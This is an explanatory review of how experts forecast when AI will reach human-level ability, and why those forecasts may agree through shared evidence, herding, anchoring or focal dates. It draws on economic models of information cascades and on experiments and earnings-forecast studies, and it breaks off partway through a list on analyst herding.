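# Herding, anchoring and focal dates in expert forecasts of AI progress

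## How AI progress is forecast, and why forecasts might agree

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often the ability to do all or nearly all of the work that people do. Academic surveyors, forecasting websites, think tanks and small research groups publish these forecasts, and governments and companies use them for planning. Nobody can check a date that lies years ahead, so it is natural for readers to look for reassurance in agreement among forecasters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, that expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. They argue that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal, but add that every method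 has significant limitations.

Two forecasts from 2026 show why such agreement needs a closer look. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median member of a large expert panel surveyed in April and May put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Both dates reach the public as expert opinion. They are 23 years apart, yet all six people who wrote the November forecast, for a small group called the AI Futures Project, settled on the same year.

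### Who makes the forecasts, and what they see first

In a one-off survey, organisers send a questionnaire to a large sample of researchers. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. Respondents answer separately, which leaves little room for copying within a round, though they may well have read the results of earlier rounds. They are specialists in AI research, not in forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out, and they earn nothing extra for being right.

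A repeated panel surveys the same people over time, so its organisers can see individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with a survey roughly every month, since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, count 339 experts in its first three surveys: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes under a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected reward when they report what they really believe. The organisers report the results and later repeat some questions, so panellists can see how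 their answers compared with everyone else's before answering again.

Anyone can take part on a forecasting platform. Metaculus, a website whose users assign probabilities to future events, displays a combined forecast called the community prediction. The site hides it for a time on some questions, but otherwise users can see it before they enter or revise their own forecasts. The combined forecast is usually accurate, so a user who always copied it would earn a good accuracy score. In a prediction market such as Manifold, the price is the forecast, and every trader sees it before betting. Sarma and colleagues warn that the people who choose to join may be disproportionately technologists of a particular kind, and that some have a financial stake in the AI industry.

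Small teams produce the remaining dates with models and scenarios. A compute-based model starts from an anchor, such as an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and projects the year in which developers will have that much available. The researcher Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 and got a median of about 2050. A scenario is a story of events told period by period. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based *AI 2027* on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI, and introduced it by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Teams that use these methods read widely, including other people's forecasts. This is sound research practice, but it means that a team's date already reflects some of the opinions a reader might want to check it against.

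### What the dates refer to

Forecasters who name the same year may have different events in mind, because AGI has no settled definition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so they had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

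Lifland and colleagues forecast a different milestone, the point at which a company would rather rely solely on automated AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. That milestone covers a single occupation, and the system could exist inside one company long before anyone could buy it. This difference explains only part of the 23-year gap, since they also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, which is at least as high a bar of ability as the panel's. They also had newer evidence. The largest single influence on their forecast was a report by the evaluation group METR, published months after the panel had answered, on the pace of progress at Anthropic.

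ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the organisers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined 2023 forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, although one would expect the two dates to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

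Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date, but the wording that respondents read excluded deployment. Sarma and colleagues also list an older definition of HLMI, under which machines need only match a typical human in most professions.

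### The median and the most likely year

A timeline is a spread of probability over years, and the single date in a headline is a summary of that spread. A hypothetical forecaster might divide her probability for when AGI arrives as follows.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 71% |
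| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 86% |
| After 2050, or never | 14% | 100% |

Her most likely year for AGI, or mode, is 2027. Her median is 2030, the first year by which she thinks AGI is at least 50% likely to have arrived. A journalist could accurately report that she thinks 2027 is the most likely year, even though she puts the chance that 2027 passes without AGI at 82%. Her median is later than her mode because AGI could arrive only a little before 2027 but much later than it, which gives her forecast a long tail. The title of *AI 2027* led to confusion between the two measures, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

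Two forecasters can share a mode, the year each considers most likely, and still disagree about most of the rest of their distributions. A forecaster who puts 8% on 2027 and 2% on each later year has a mode of 2027 but a median of 2048.

Attaching a condition to a question also moves the median. If the forecaster in the table assumes that AGI arrives by 2050, the last row drops out, the probabilities in the other rows rise in proportion, and her median moves from 2030 to 2029. The panel's date of 2050 is conditional too, because panellists named a year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

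### Herding, anchoring and focal dates

Herding means moving one's forecast towards other people's forecasts further than one's evidence justifies. Suppose a woman reads the notices outside a building site and predicts that a new railway station will open in October. She is herding if she changes her forecast to July because three colleagues say June, when they have read the same notices and know nothing more. If one of them worked for the builder, moving towards June would be sensible, because that colleague would be better informed. Adopting another person's forecast out of trust in that person is deference, and it is wise if the trust is well placed. Herding is hard to measure because an outsider who sees only the woman's forecast of July cannot tell these cases apart.

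Anchoring is the tendency for estimates to move toward a number one has just seen, whether or not the number is informative. A shopper who sees a coat marked down from £400 will tend to think it worth more than a shopper who sees the same coat marked down from £200. Anchoring can affect people who have not seen anyone else's estimate. Survey organisers often supply a current figure because it is hard to forecast growth without one. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, they showed respondents a starting level of 2%, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implied about 4%. The median expert answered 18%. Any effect of the lower figure applied to the whole panel, so taking the median could not remove it.

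A focal date is a year that many people settle on because it is prominent or round, or because they expect others to name it. For example, a builder and a customer may agree that a kitchen will be ready by Christmas, though nothing in the plans suggests that date. Similarly, a survey respondent who cannot decide between 2046 and 2053 may answer 2050 because it is a round number.

### Three explanations of agreement

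Averaging many forecasts works because independent errors tend to cancel. Murphy and colleagues note that the "wisdom of the crowd", as researchers usually define it, assumes independent and unbiased judgments. So it matters why forecasters agree, and there are three broad possibilities.

Forecasters can agree without copying one another because many of them use the same public evidence. One example is METR's time horizon, which measures AI ability by the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. When the latest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what it would be by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The groups differed more on when an AI would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037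 respectively.

If shared evidence produces agreement, forecasts should agree closely near the data and diverge further out, which is roughly the pattern here. Forecasts should also move after public news, even among people who have never seen anyone else's, and forecasters should cite the same sources in their written reasons. But anchoring on 1.5 hours would explain the near-term figures about as well. Even when nobody copies, agreement from shared evidence is weaker evidence that the forecasts are right than it seems, because a flaw in METR's measure would mislead everyone in the same direction.

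Forecasts might also agree because of social influence, which includes herding, deference and the attraction of focal dates. If so, forecasts should converge after people see one another's numbers, even without news. Colleagues and friends should agree more than strangers with the same information do, and people should answer differently in private. LEAP provides a possible example. In 2025 and again in 2026, its panellists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. The superforecasters may have moved towards the experts, but AI progress in the nine months between the surveys could have persuaded them on its merits.

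Murphy and colleagues also found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people they had invited. When they reduced that group's weight to match its share of those invited, the combined results barely changed. The movement's over-representation is therefore unlikely to have produced the panel's medians, though reweighting cannot remove any influence that had already spread beyond its members.

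The remaining possibility is that the agreement is an artefact of how organisers word questions and summarise answers. If so, it should appear or vanish when the wording or the summary changes, even though the forecasters' knowledge stays the same. The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts shows how much wording might matter. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that LEAP panellists would have reported a different median if the organisers had asked in another way.

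Differences in question wording can create apparent agreement between forecasts as easily as apparent disagreement. The ESPAI date of 2047 and the LEAP date of 2050 are close, but they are for different events. In 2023, ESPAI respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task, including physical work. In 2026, the LEAP panel estimated when there would be a system for non-physical work that most of the panel would recognise as AGI. If the two groups had held the same views about the technology, their dates should probably have differed.

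Summaries can also hide disagreement within a group. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

These explanations can all be true at once, and published dates alone rarely show which ones apply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that companies would rather keep than their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and that Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The two men had followed the same news and worked on the same model, and they publish their forecasts side by side.

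## Why forecasters copy one another: the theory

Kokotajlo and Lifland may have moved their dates together because one influenced the other, or because both responded to the same news. Economists have studied this kind of question since the early 1990s, mostly in investors, managers and economic forecasters. Their models include several reasons why a sensible person might repeat other people's forecasts, and one strong reason to differ.

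### Information cascades

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 people who arrive one at a time. Everyone knows there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip. It cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her own tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision. All 100 people end up in A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

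Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently developed the same idea in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and named it an informational cascade. A person is in a cascade when her best choice is the same whatever her own evidence suggests.

Suppose forecasters announce, one after another, whether they expect an AI milestone to come early or late, and the two outcomes are equally likely at the outset. Each forecaster has private evidence that is right with probability 2/3. Everyone sees the earlier announcements but not the evidence behind them. If the announcements and her own evidence together leave the two outcomes equally likely, a forecaster follows her own evidence.

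1. The first forecaster announces what her evidence suggests.
2. The second does the same. If her evidence conflicts with the first announcement, the two cancel out, and because she is torn she follows her own.
3. If the first two announcements differ, the third forecaster starts afresh. If both were "early", she has two pieces of evidence for early and at most one for late, so she announces "early" whatever her own evidence.
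4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have announced "early" in any case, so she ignores that announcement. She has the same two pieces of evidence to go on and also announces "early", as does everyone after her.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one answer leads by two. If p is the probability that a forecaster's evidence is right, the first two forecasters are both right with probability p², or 4/9, and both wrong with probability (1−p)², or 1/9. Otherwise the lead returns to zero and the same probabilities apply to the next pair. So the probability that a cascade is wrong is (1−p)² / (p² + (1−p)²), which is 0.2 here. The probability that no cascade has started after ten forecasters is below 2%.

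The chance of error stays at 20% however many people follow, because the followers add no evidence. A thousand forecasters in a cascade are about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent ones, which would be wrong 21% of the time. A majority vote of 101 independent forecasters would be wrong less than once in a thousand. The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on what forecasters do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that they toss a coin, which makes a second announcement weaker evidence than in the example. By their formula, this raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7, or about 29%.

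Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is easy to break. Suppose a thousand forecasters have announced "early", and someone publishes a single finding that points to "late" and is as reliable as one forecaster's private evidence. The lead for "early" falls from two pieces of evidence to one. The next forecaster whose own evidence suggests "late" faces a tie and says "late". Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why long-standing fashions and opinions can collapse after a small shock. A sudden shift in AI timelines after modest news would fit this pattern, though the news might also have been more important than it looked.

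The order in which people speak can make matters worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), considers a first speaker whose evidence is only slightly better than everyone else's. The second person should follow her even against contrary evidence, and so should everyone after that. The group's choices then reflect only the first speaker's evidence, and in the example above the chance of error rises from 20% to almost a third. According to the review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders. Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices, and Metaculus does something similar by temporarily hiding the community prediction.

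Strict cascades need coarse answers, a qualification that matters for AI timelines. A forecaster who can only say "early" or "late" may give the same answer whatever her evidence, but one who names a year can move it a little in response, and later forecasters can learn from the change. Finer answers help less, though, when the evidence is weak. In one of the review's calculations, where private signals are right only 51% of the time, raising the number of possible answers from 3 to 49 brings no gain, because people still settle on the middle answer or one near it.

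The second qualification is that each forecaster in the example gives the earlier announcements exactly the weight they deserve, so a cascade is not herding in the sense of moving further than the evidence justifies. It would become herding if the tenth forecaster counted the nine earlier announcements as nine separate pieces of evidence, when they might reflect only two.

### Reputation and contests

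Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model managers who care about seeming competent, whereas the people in a cascade care only about being right. Two managers decide in turn whether to make an investment. Able managers have useful evidence and the others have only noise, but neither manager knows which kind she is. Employers judge them after seeing both decisions and the outcome. If able managers tend to see the same evidence, they will also tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who is wrong may then seem unlucky rather than incompetent if her colleague was wrong too. So the second manager may copy the first even if her own evidence favors the opposite decision.

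In a comment on that model, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers can copy one another even when able managers do not see the same evidence. A manager looks able if her evidence seems to have matched the outcome, so she wants to appear to have had the evidence most likely to match it. Suppose everyone initially gives an investment a 60% chance of success, and the first manager reveals favourable evidence by investing. If a second manager has equally reliable unfavourable evidence, the two cancel out and she still thinks success is 60% likely. Favourable evidence is therefore more likely to look right in hindsight, so she invests too.

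Reputation can distort a forecast even when there is nobody to copy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who combines a public expectation with private evidence. Her honest forecast is ws + (1−w)m, where s is the date her private evidence suggests, m is the date the public expects, and w is the weight her evidence deserves. The weight w increases with the precision of her evidence relative to the public's.

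Suppose the public expects a milestone in 2040, a forecaster's private evidence suggests 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035. An audience that believes her forecast is honest can infer that her evidence suggested 2030. But she thinks 2035 is the best estimate, so she expects her evidence to look five years too early when the milestone arrives. She would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had suggested 2035. An honest forecaster with that evidence would publish 2037.5, halfway between 2035 and 2040, so she publishes that date instead.

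An audience that understands this incentive will not take her date at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that no forecaster can then credibly communicate her exact evidence. She may be able to convey only whether it suggests an earlier or later date than the public expects. Her forecast is no longer biased towards the public's date, but it contains less information.

A contest has the opposite effect. Suppose many forecasters compete for a prize that goes to whoever comes closest and is split between joint winners. Our forecaster is most likely to win if she publishes 2035. If she moves slightly towards 2030, that chance hardly falls, because probabilities change little near the peak of a bell curve. But her expected share of the prize grows noticeably, because the further the truth is from 2040, the fewer rivals will have guessed it. When all the contestants reason this way, each gives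 her private evidence more weight than it deserves.

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on her private evidence | Date she publishes |
|---|---|---|
| To be as accurate as possible | 50% | 2035 |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 25% | 2037.5 |
| To win a contest with a shared prize | 62% | 2033.8 |

Real forecasters often want all three. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined the reputation and contest incentives in one model and found that they cancel out only at one exact balance. They also discuss forecasters who know how good they are. Better forecasters have more reason to depart from the public expectation, so someone who wants to signal her skill may exaggerate how far she departs from it. An audience may also reward optimism, as when a bank's analysts gain business by praising its clients. The head of an AI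 company who is raising money may have a comparable reason to name an early date. Several people with that incentive could name similar early dates without copying one another.

Many AI forecasters publish a whole probability distribution as well as a single year. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* (2022) extends the theory to these distributions. Experts who want to resemble their colleagues centre their distributions too close together and make them too wide. A group of timelines with similar medians and very wide ranges might therefore be a sign of herding. But honest forecasters who share the same evidence and have little confidence in it would produce much the same pattern.

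### Focal dates

Forecasters can also arrive at the same date when there is no earlier forecast to copy. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking a small, informal group where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without being able to communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, except that each person expects the other to think of it. Economists call such an answer a focal point.

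Years that end a decade or a century stand out on a calendar. A respondent who answers 2050 only because she cannot decide between nearby years is rounding, and she need not think about other respondents. The people in Schelling's examples had a further motive, because they gained by matching one another. A forecaster may gain too if she writes for planners who want a common date, or for readers who have a particular year in mind. The incentive is strongest if organisers cannot wait decades for the outcome and instead score each forecast against the group's median, because her best answer is then the year she expects the others to name.

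A year can also become prominent because of a book title or a widely quoted prediction. Even forecasters who doubt the prediction may then choose that year if they expect readers to recognise it.

If evidence alone determined forecasts, about as many people should name 2049 or 2051 as 2050, so a spike at 2050 suggests another influence, such as rounding or coordination on a focal date. Rounding can make similar forecasts identical, but it will not move a forecaster from 2070 to 2030. Coordination on a famous year could in principle produce a shift that large.

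### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among forecasters, whatever its cause, is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the actual group. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n−1)ρ). This formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging tends to cancel the independent parts of the errors but not the shared part.

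| Number of forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 forecasts is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones. The equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a larger survey would barely help. If each forecaster's typical error is ten years, the average of 1,000 forecasts will typically be wrong by about four months if the errors are independent, but by about four and a half years if their correlation is 0.2.

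An organiser cannot detect this problem from the spread of answers, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount. If the organiser treated the thousand answers as independent, they would report a margin of error of a few months. No one can yet measure ρ for the arrival of AGI, since forecasters' errors are unknown until it happens. Researchers can estimate ρ from questions that resolve within a year or two, but errors about the distant future may be more strongly correlated, for example if everyone extrapolates the same trend.

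Marinovic and colleagues point out that even honest forecasters with independent evidence produce an average that leans too far towards the public expectation. Suppose that a thousand forecasters resemble the woman in the earlier example, and that their private evidence suggests 2030 on average. Each gives equal weight to their own evidence and the public expectation of 2040, so their average forecast is 2035. Someone who could see all the private evidence would choose a date very close to 2030, because a thousand independent findings should outweigh one public expectation. If forecasters also give their own evidence too little weight, the average leans further towards the public expectation, and adding more forecasters can make it less informative.

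### Telling copying from shared evidence

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the general problem of telling influence from common causes. He called it the reflection problem, comparing it to watching a person and her image in a mirror. The two move together, so an observer who did not understand mirrors could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements or reflected them.

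Suppose some news would by itself move each forecaster's date by c years, and each forecaster also moves by a fraction b of any change in the group's average. The average then moves by c/(1−b) years. If everyone's date moves by two years, forecasters may have responded to the news alone (c = 2, b = 0), or the news may have justified a change of only one year, which mutual influence doubled (c = 1, b = 0.5). The published dates are the same in both cases. Forecasters who talk to one another also tend to have similar jobs, training and reading, which makes it harder to separate mutual influence from a shared response to news.

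A narrow spread of forecasts does not settle whether forecasters are copying one another either. Suppose that public information points to a milestone in 2040, give or take ten years, and that each forecaster's private evidence has a typical error of 30 years. An honest forecaster then gives her private evidence only a tenth of the weight. Forecasts will typically differ from their average by only about three years, even though each forecaster is still uncertain by more than nine years either way. The forecasts are close together because they rest mostly on the same public information.

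One way to study copying is to ask for forecasts before respondents see anyone else's, then reveal the group's answers and allow revisions. The change between rounds shows how far people moved in response to the group. It does not capture opinions they absorbed beforehand, and some of the movement may be sensible learning from better-informed colleagues. Researchers can also compare anonymous forecasts with signed ones, on the theory that people have less reason to protect their reputations when nobody can identify them. Marinovic and colleagues warn that this comparison may fail, because economic forecasters often seem to send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

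A randomised experiment avoids the reflection problem. Researchers show other people's forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and withhold them from the rest. Since both halves have seen the same news, any difference between them must come from the numbers shown. To separate learning from anchoring, researchers could show some respondents an openly arbitrary number. Respondents have no good reason to move towards it, so any such movement would be a mistake. If the number is a real median forecast, researchers still have to work out how far respondents should have moved.

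Researchers can also test existing forecasts for predictable revisions. An honest forecast uses everything the forecaster knows, so nothing she knew at the time should predict how she later revises it. Suppose that panellists saw the group's median before they answered. If those furthest from it regularly move towards it in the next round without any news, they gave it the wrong weight the first time. Once outcomes are known, researchers can apply the same test to errors. In the models of Ottaviani and Sørensen, forecasters who shade towards the public expectation make errors that are negatively correlated with their forecasts, while contestants who exaggerate make errors that are positively correlated with theirs. However, an unexpected event can make everyone wrong in the same direction, so a thousand forecasts of one event provide far less evidence than a thousand independent observations.

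Whole probability distributions are more useful than single dates for distinguishing herding from private information. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that infinitely many combinations of the two fit the data equally well when each expert gives only a point forecast, but only two combinations fit when experts give probability distributions.

### Which mechanisms fit which forecasts

In an anonymous one-off survey such as ESPAI, nobody can praise or blame respondents for their answers, so reputation and contests have as little influence as cascades do. Agreement is more likely to come from rounding, numbers in the questionnaire, shared evidence, or opinions respondents had picked up beforehand.

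A public platform such as Metaculus comes closer to the conditions of a cascade, but users give probabilities on a fine scale and can revise them, so their forecasts should still add some new information. Rewarding accuracy alone encourages users to copy the community prediction, while offering prizes only to the top few gives them a reason to depart from it. In a prediction market, only people who disagree with the price have a reason to trade, because the others expect no profit.

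Authors who sign their forecasts have the most to gain or lose in reputation. A newcomer may feel safer near the consensus, while an established forecaster's reputation can survive a mistake and may gain more attention from a bold date. Signed forecasts are also the easiest for others to defer to. Unlike the forecasters in all these models, members of small teams such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's share their reasons as well as their dates. Each can weigh the other's evidence, so a strict cascade should not form between them. Their errors may still be highly correlated, since they work from the same forecasting model.

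## Herding and anchoring measured in experiments and in other professions

Theory predicts that forecasters copy each other under some incentives and exaggerate their differences under others, so we need measurements to tell which is more common. Researchers have mostly studied settings where they can check the answers, such as guessing games and forecasts of company earnings and monthly economic statistics. Two cases from the sciences are closer to AI timelines because the experts had to settle on a figure long before anyone could check it.

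### Anchoring on an arbitrary number

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

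In another of their experiments, the anchor came from the participants' own arithmetic. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. A forecaster who starts from a projection of computing power and adjusts for what it leaves out could make the same mistake without seeing anyone else's forecast.

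Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a related experiment with 36 groups of participants, using questions such as the height of Mount Everest, and again found large effects. The starting numbers did not look random, though, so some participants may have reasonably treated them as hints. The wheel of fortune experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because participants could see that the wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations.

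### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, tested in groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. They answered each question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, all 12 individual estimates, or nothing new, depending on the question. They were paid only for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

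Students' estimates converged when they saw other people's estimates, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues combined the answers with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few enormous guesses. Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre. The students' first guesses had an ordinary average of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132.

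Convergence also made the groups' estimates misleading to an outsider, because the truth ended up nearer the edge of each group's range. The outsider would have had to include about one more estimate on each side to capture it. The students also became more confident, even though their group had not become more accurate.

Forecasters' estimates can converge without the group's average becoming more accurate, because the squared error of that average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two forecasters say 2030 and 2050, and the event happens in 2045. Their average, 2040, is five years off, so its squared error is 25. Individually they are 15 and five years off, which gives an average squared error of 125, and the variance is 100. If they see each other's dates and move to 2038 and 2042, the average individual squared error falls to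 29 and the variance to 4, but the average is still 2040 and its squared error is still 25.

Convergence helps a reader who picks one of these forecasters at random, but it misleads a reader who uses the distance between them to judge the uncertainty, because the range from 2038 to 2042 excludes the truth. "Undermine" is too strong a word for what happened in Zurich if it suggests that the groups became less accurate, because their combined error fell slightly, especially among students who saw the group's average. Most of the guesses were too low and the average was usually far above most of them, so it happened to pull people in the right direction.

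In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger experiment that controlled whose answers each participant could see. In groups of 40, 1,360 people recruited online estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone answered once alone and then twice more. In 13 groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In another 13, one randomly chosen person saw the average of all the others' answers, and everyone else saw only that person's answer. People in eight control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

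The table gives the error of the group's average, in units of the standard deviation of people's first estimates.

| Group | Error at first | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally connected | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled the group towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose first estimate pulled the group away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
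| No sight of others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average estimate became more accurate in 12 of the 13 equally connected groups. People whose first estimates were good tended to change them less, so the others drifted towards them. The error of the average estimate fell by about a tenth, while the typical individual's error fell by almost a quarter.

Groups with a central person moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made the group more accurate. A central estimate less accurate than the group's average could still improve that average by pulling it towards the truth. If a jar holds 100 candies and the group's average guess is 80, a central guess of 130 is further off but still pulls the average up towards 100.

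Becker and colleagues also found that people who were accurate on one type of question were hardly more accurate than others on the next, so nobody could have picked a good central person in advance. Superforecasters in forecasting tournaments do tend to stay accurate, but the evidence comes mainly from questions that resolve within a year or so.

### Earnings forecasts with and without sight of others

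Forecasting a company's profits is closer to professional work than guessing the number of candies in a jar. On the website Estimize, founded in 2011, anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share, and about a third of users are financial professionals. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used records of which pages users opened to tell whether they had looked at other users' forecasts before making their own. Their main sample contains 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015.

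Users who had looked at other users' forecasts made more accurate forecasts than those who had not. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for the same earnings announcement, the average from users who had not looked was closer to the actual earnings 59% of the time.

Users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and those who knew least may have been the most eager to look, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors until they had entered their own. These "blind" users could still see the consensus of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that an ordinary user had entered within 24 hours of it.

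The average of the blind forecasts was closer to the truth for 62 of the 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a fifth of a cent per share, but their average was more accurate because the blind users' errors differed more and so cancelled out more.

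A second comparison from the experiment gives weaker support for blind forecasting than it first appears to. After entering a blind forecast, users could see the others and revise. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Da and Huang stress this count, but most of the ten differences were under half a cent. For the drug company Gilead, the revised average was almost three cents closer. Across all 13 companies, the total gains and total losses from blind forecasting were almost equal, at about 3.2 cents each.

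The experiment still convinced Estimize to make blind forecasting the rule in November 2015. The site's average forecast had beaten the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiment, and it did so 64% of the time for the same companies in the year after the change. Other changes to the site or its users might explain part of the improvement, but Da and Huang also found it when they compared announcements with similar numbers of forecasts.

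These users were not herding in the strict sense of giving other people's forecasts too much weight. In the main sample, even users who had looked at others' forecasts gave their private information about 1.2 times the weight it should have had, compared with about 1.7 times for those who had not looked. Looking brought each user closer to the best individual forecast but made the average worse, because early forecasts were counted again through everyone who had relied on them. Marinovic and colleagues had predicted this problem for honest forecasters who share a public expectation.

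Some users had more influence than others. Da and Huang ranked users with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, according to how often other users viewed their forecasts. The most-viewed users were no more accurate than the rest, but when their forecasts differed from the current consensus, the final consensus tended to move in their direction.

### Analysts who exaggerate

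Wall Street analysts often publish similar earnings forecasts, either because they copy one another or because they read the same company accounts. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) found a way to separate these explanations by comparing forecasts with actual earnings.

1. Take each forecast and the consensus at the time the analyst published it. Sort the forecasts into those above the consensus and those below.
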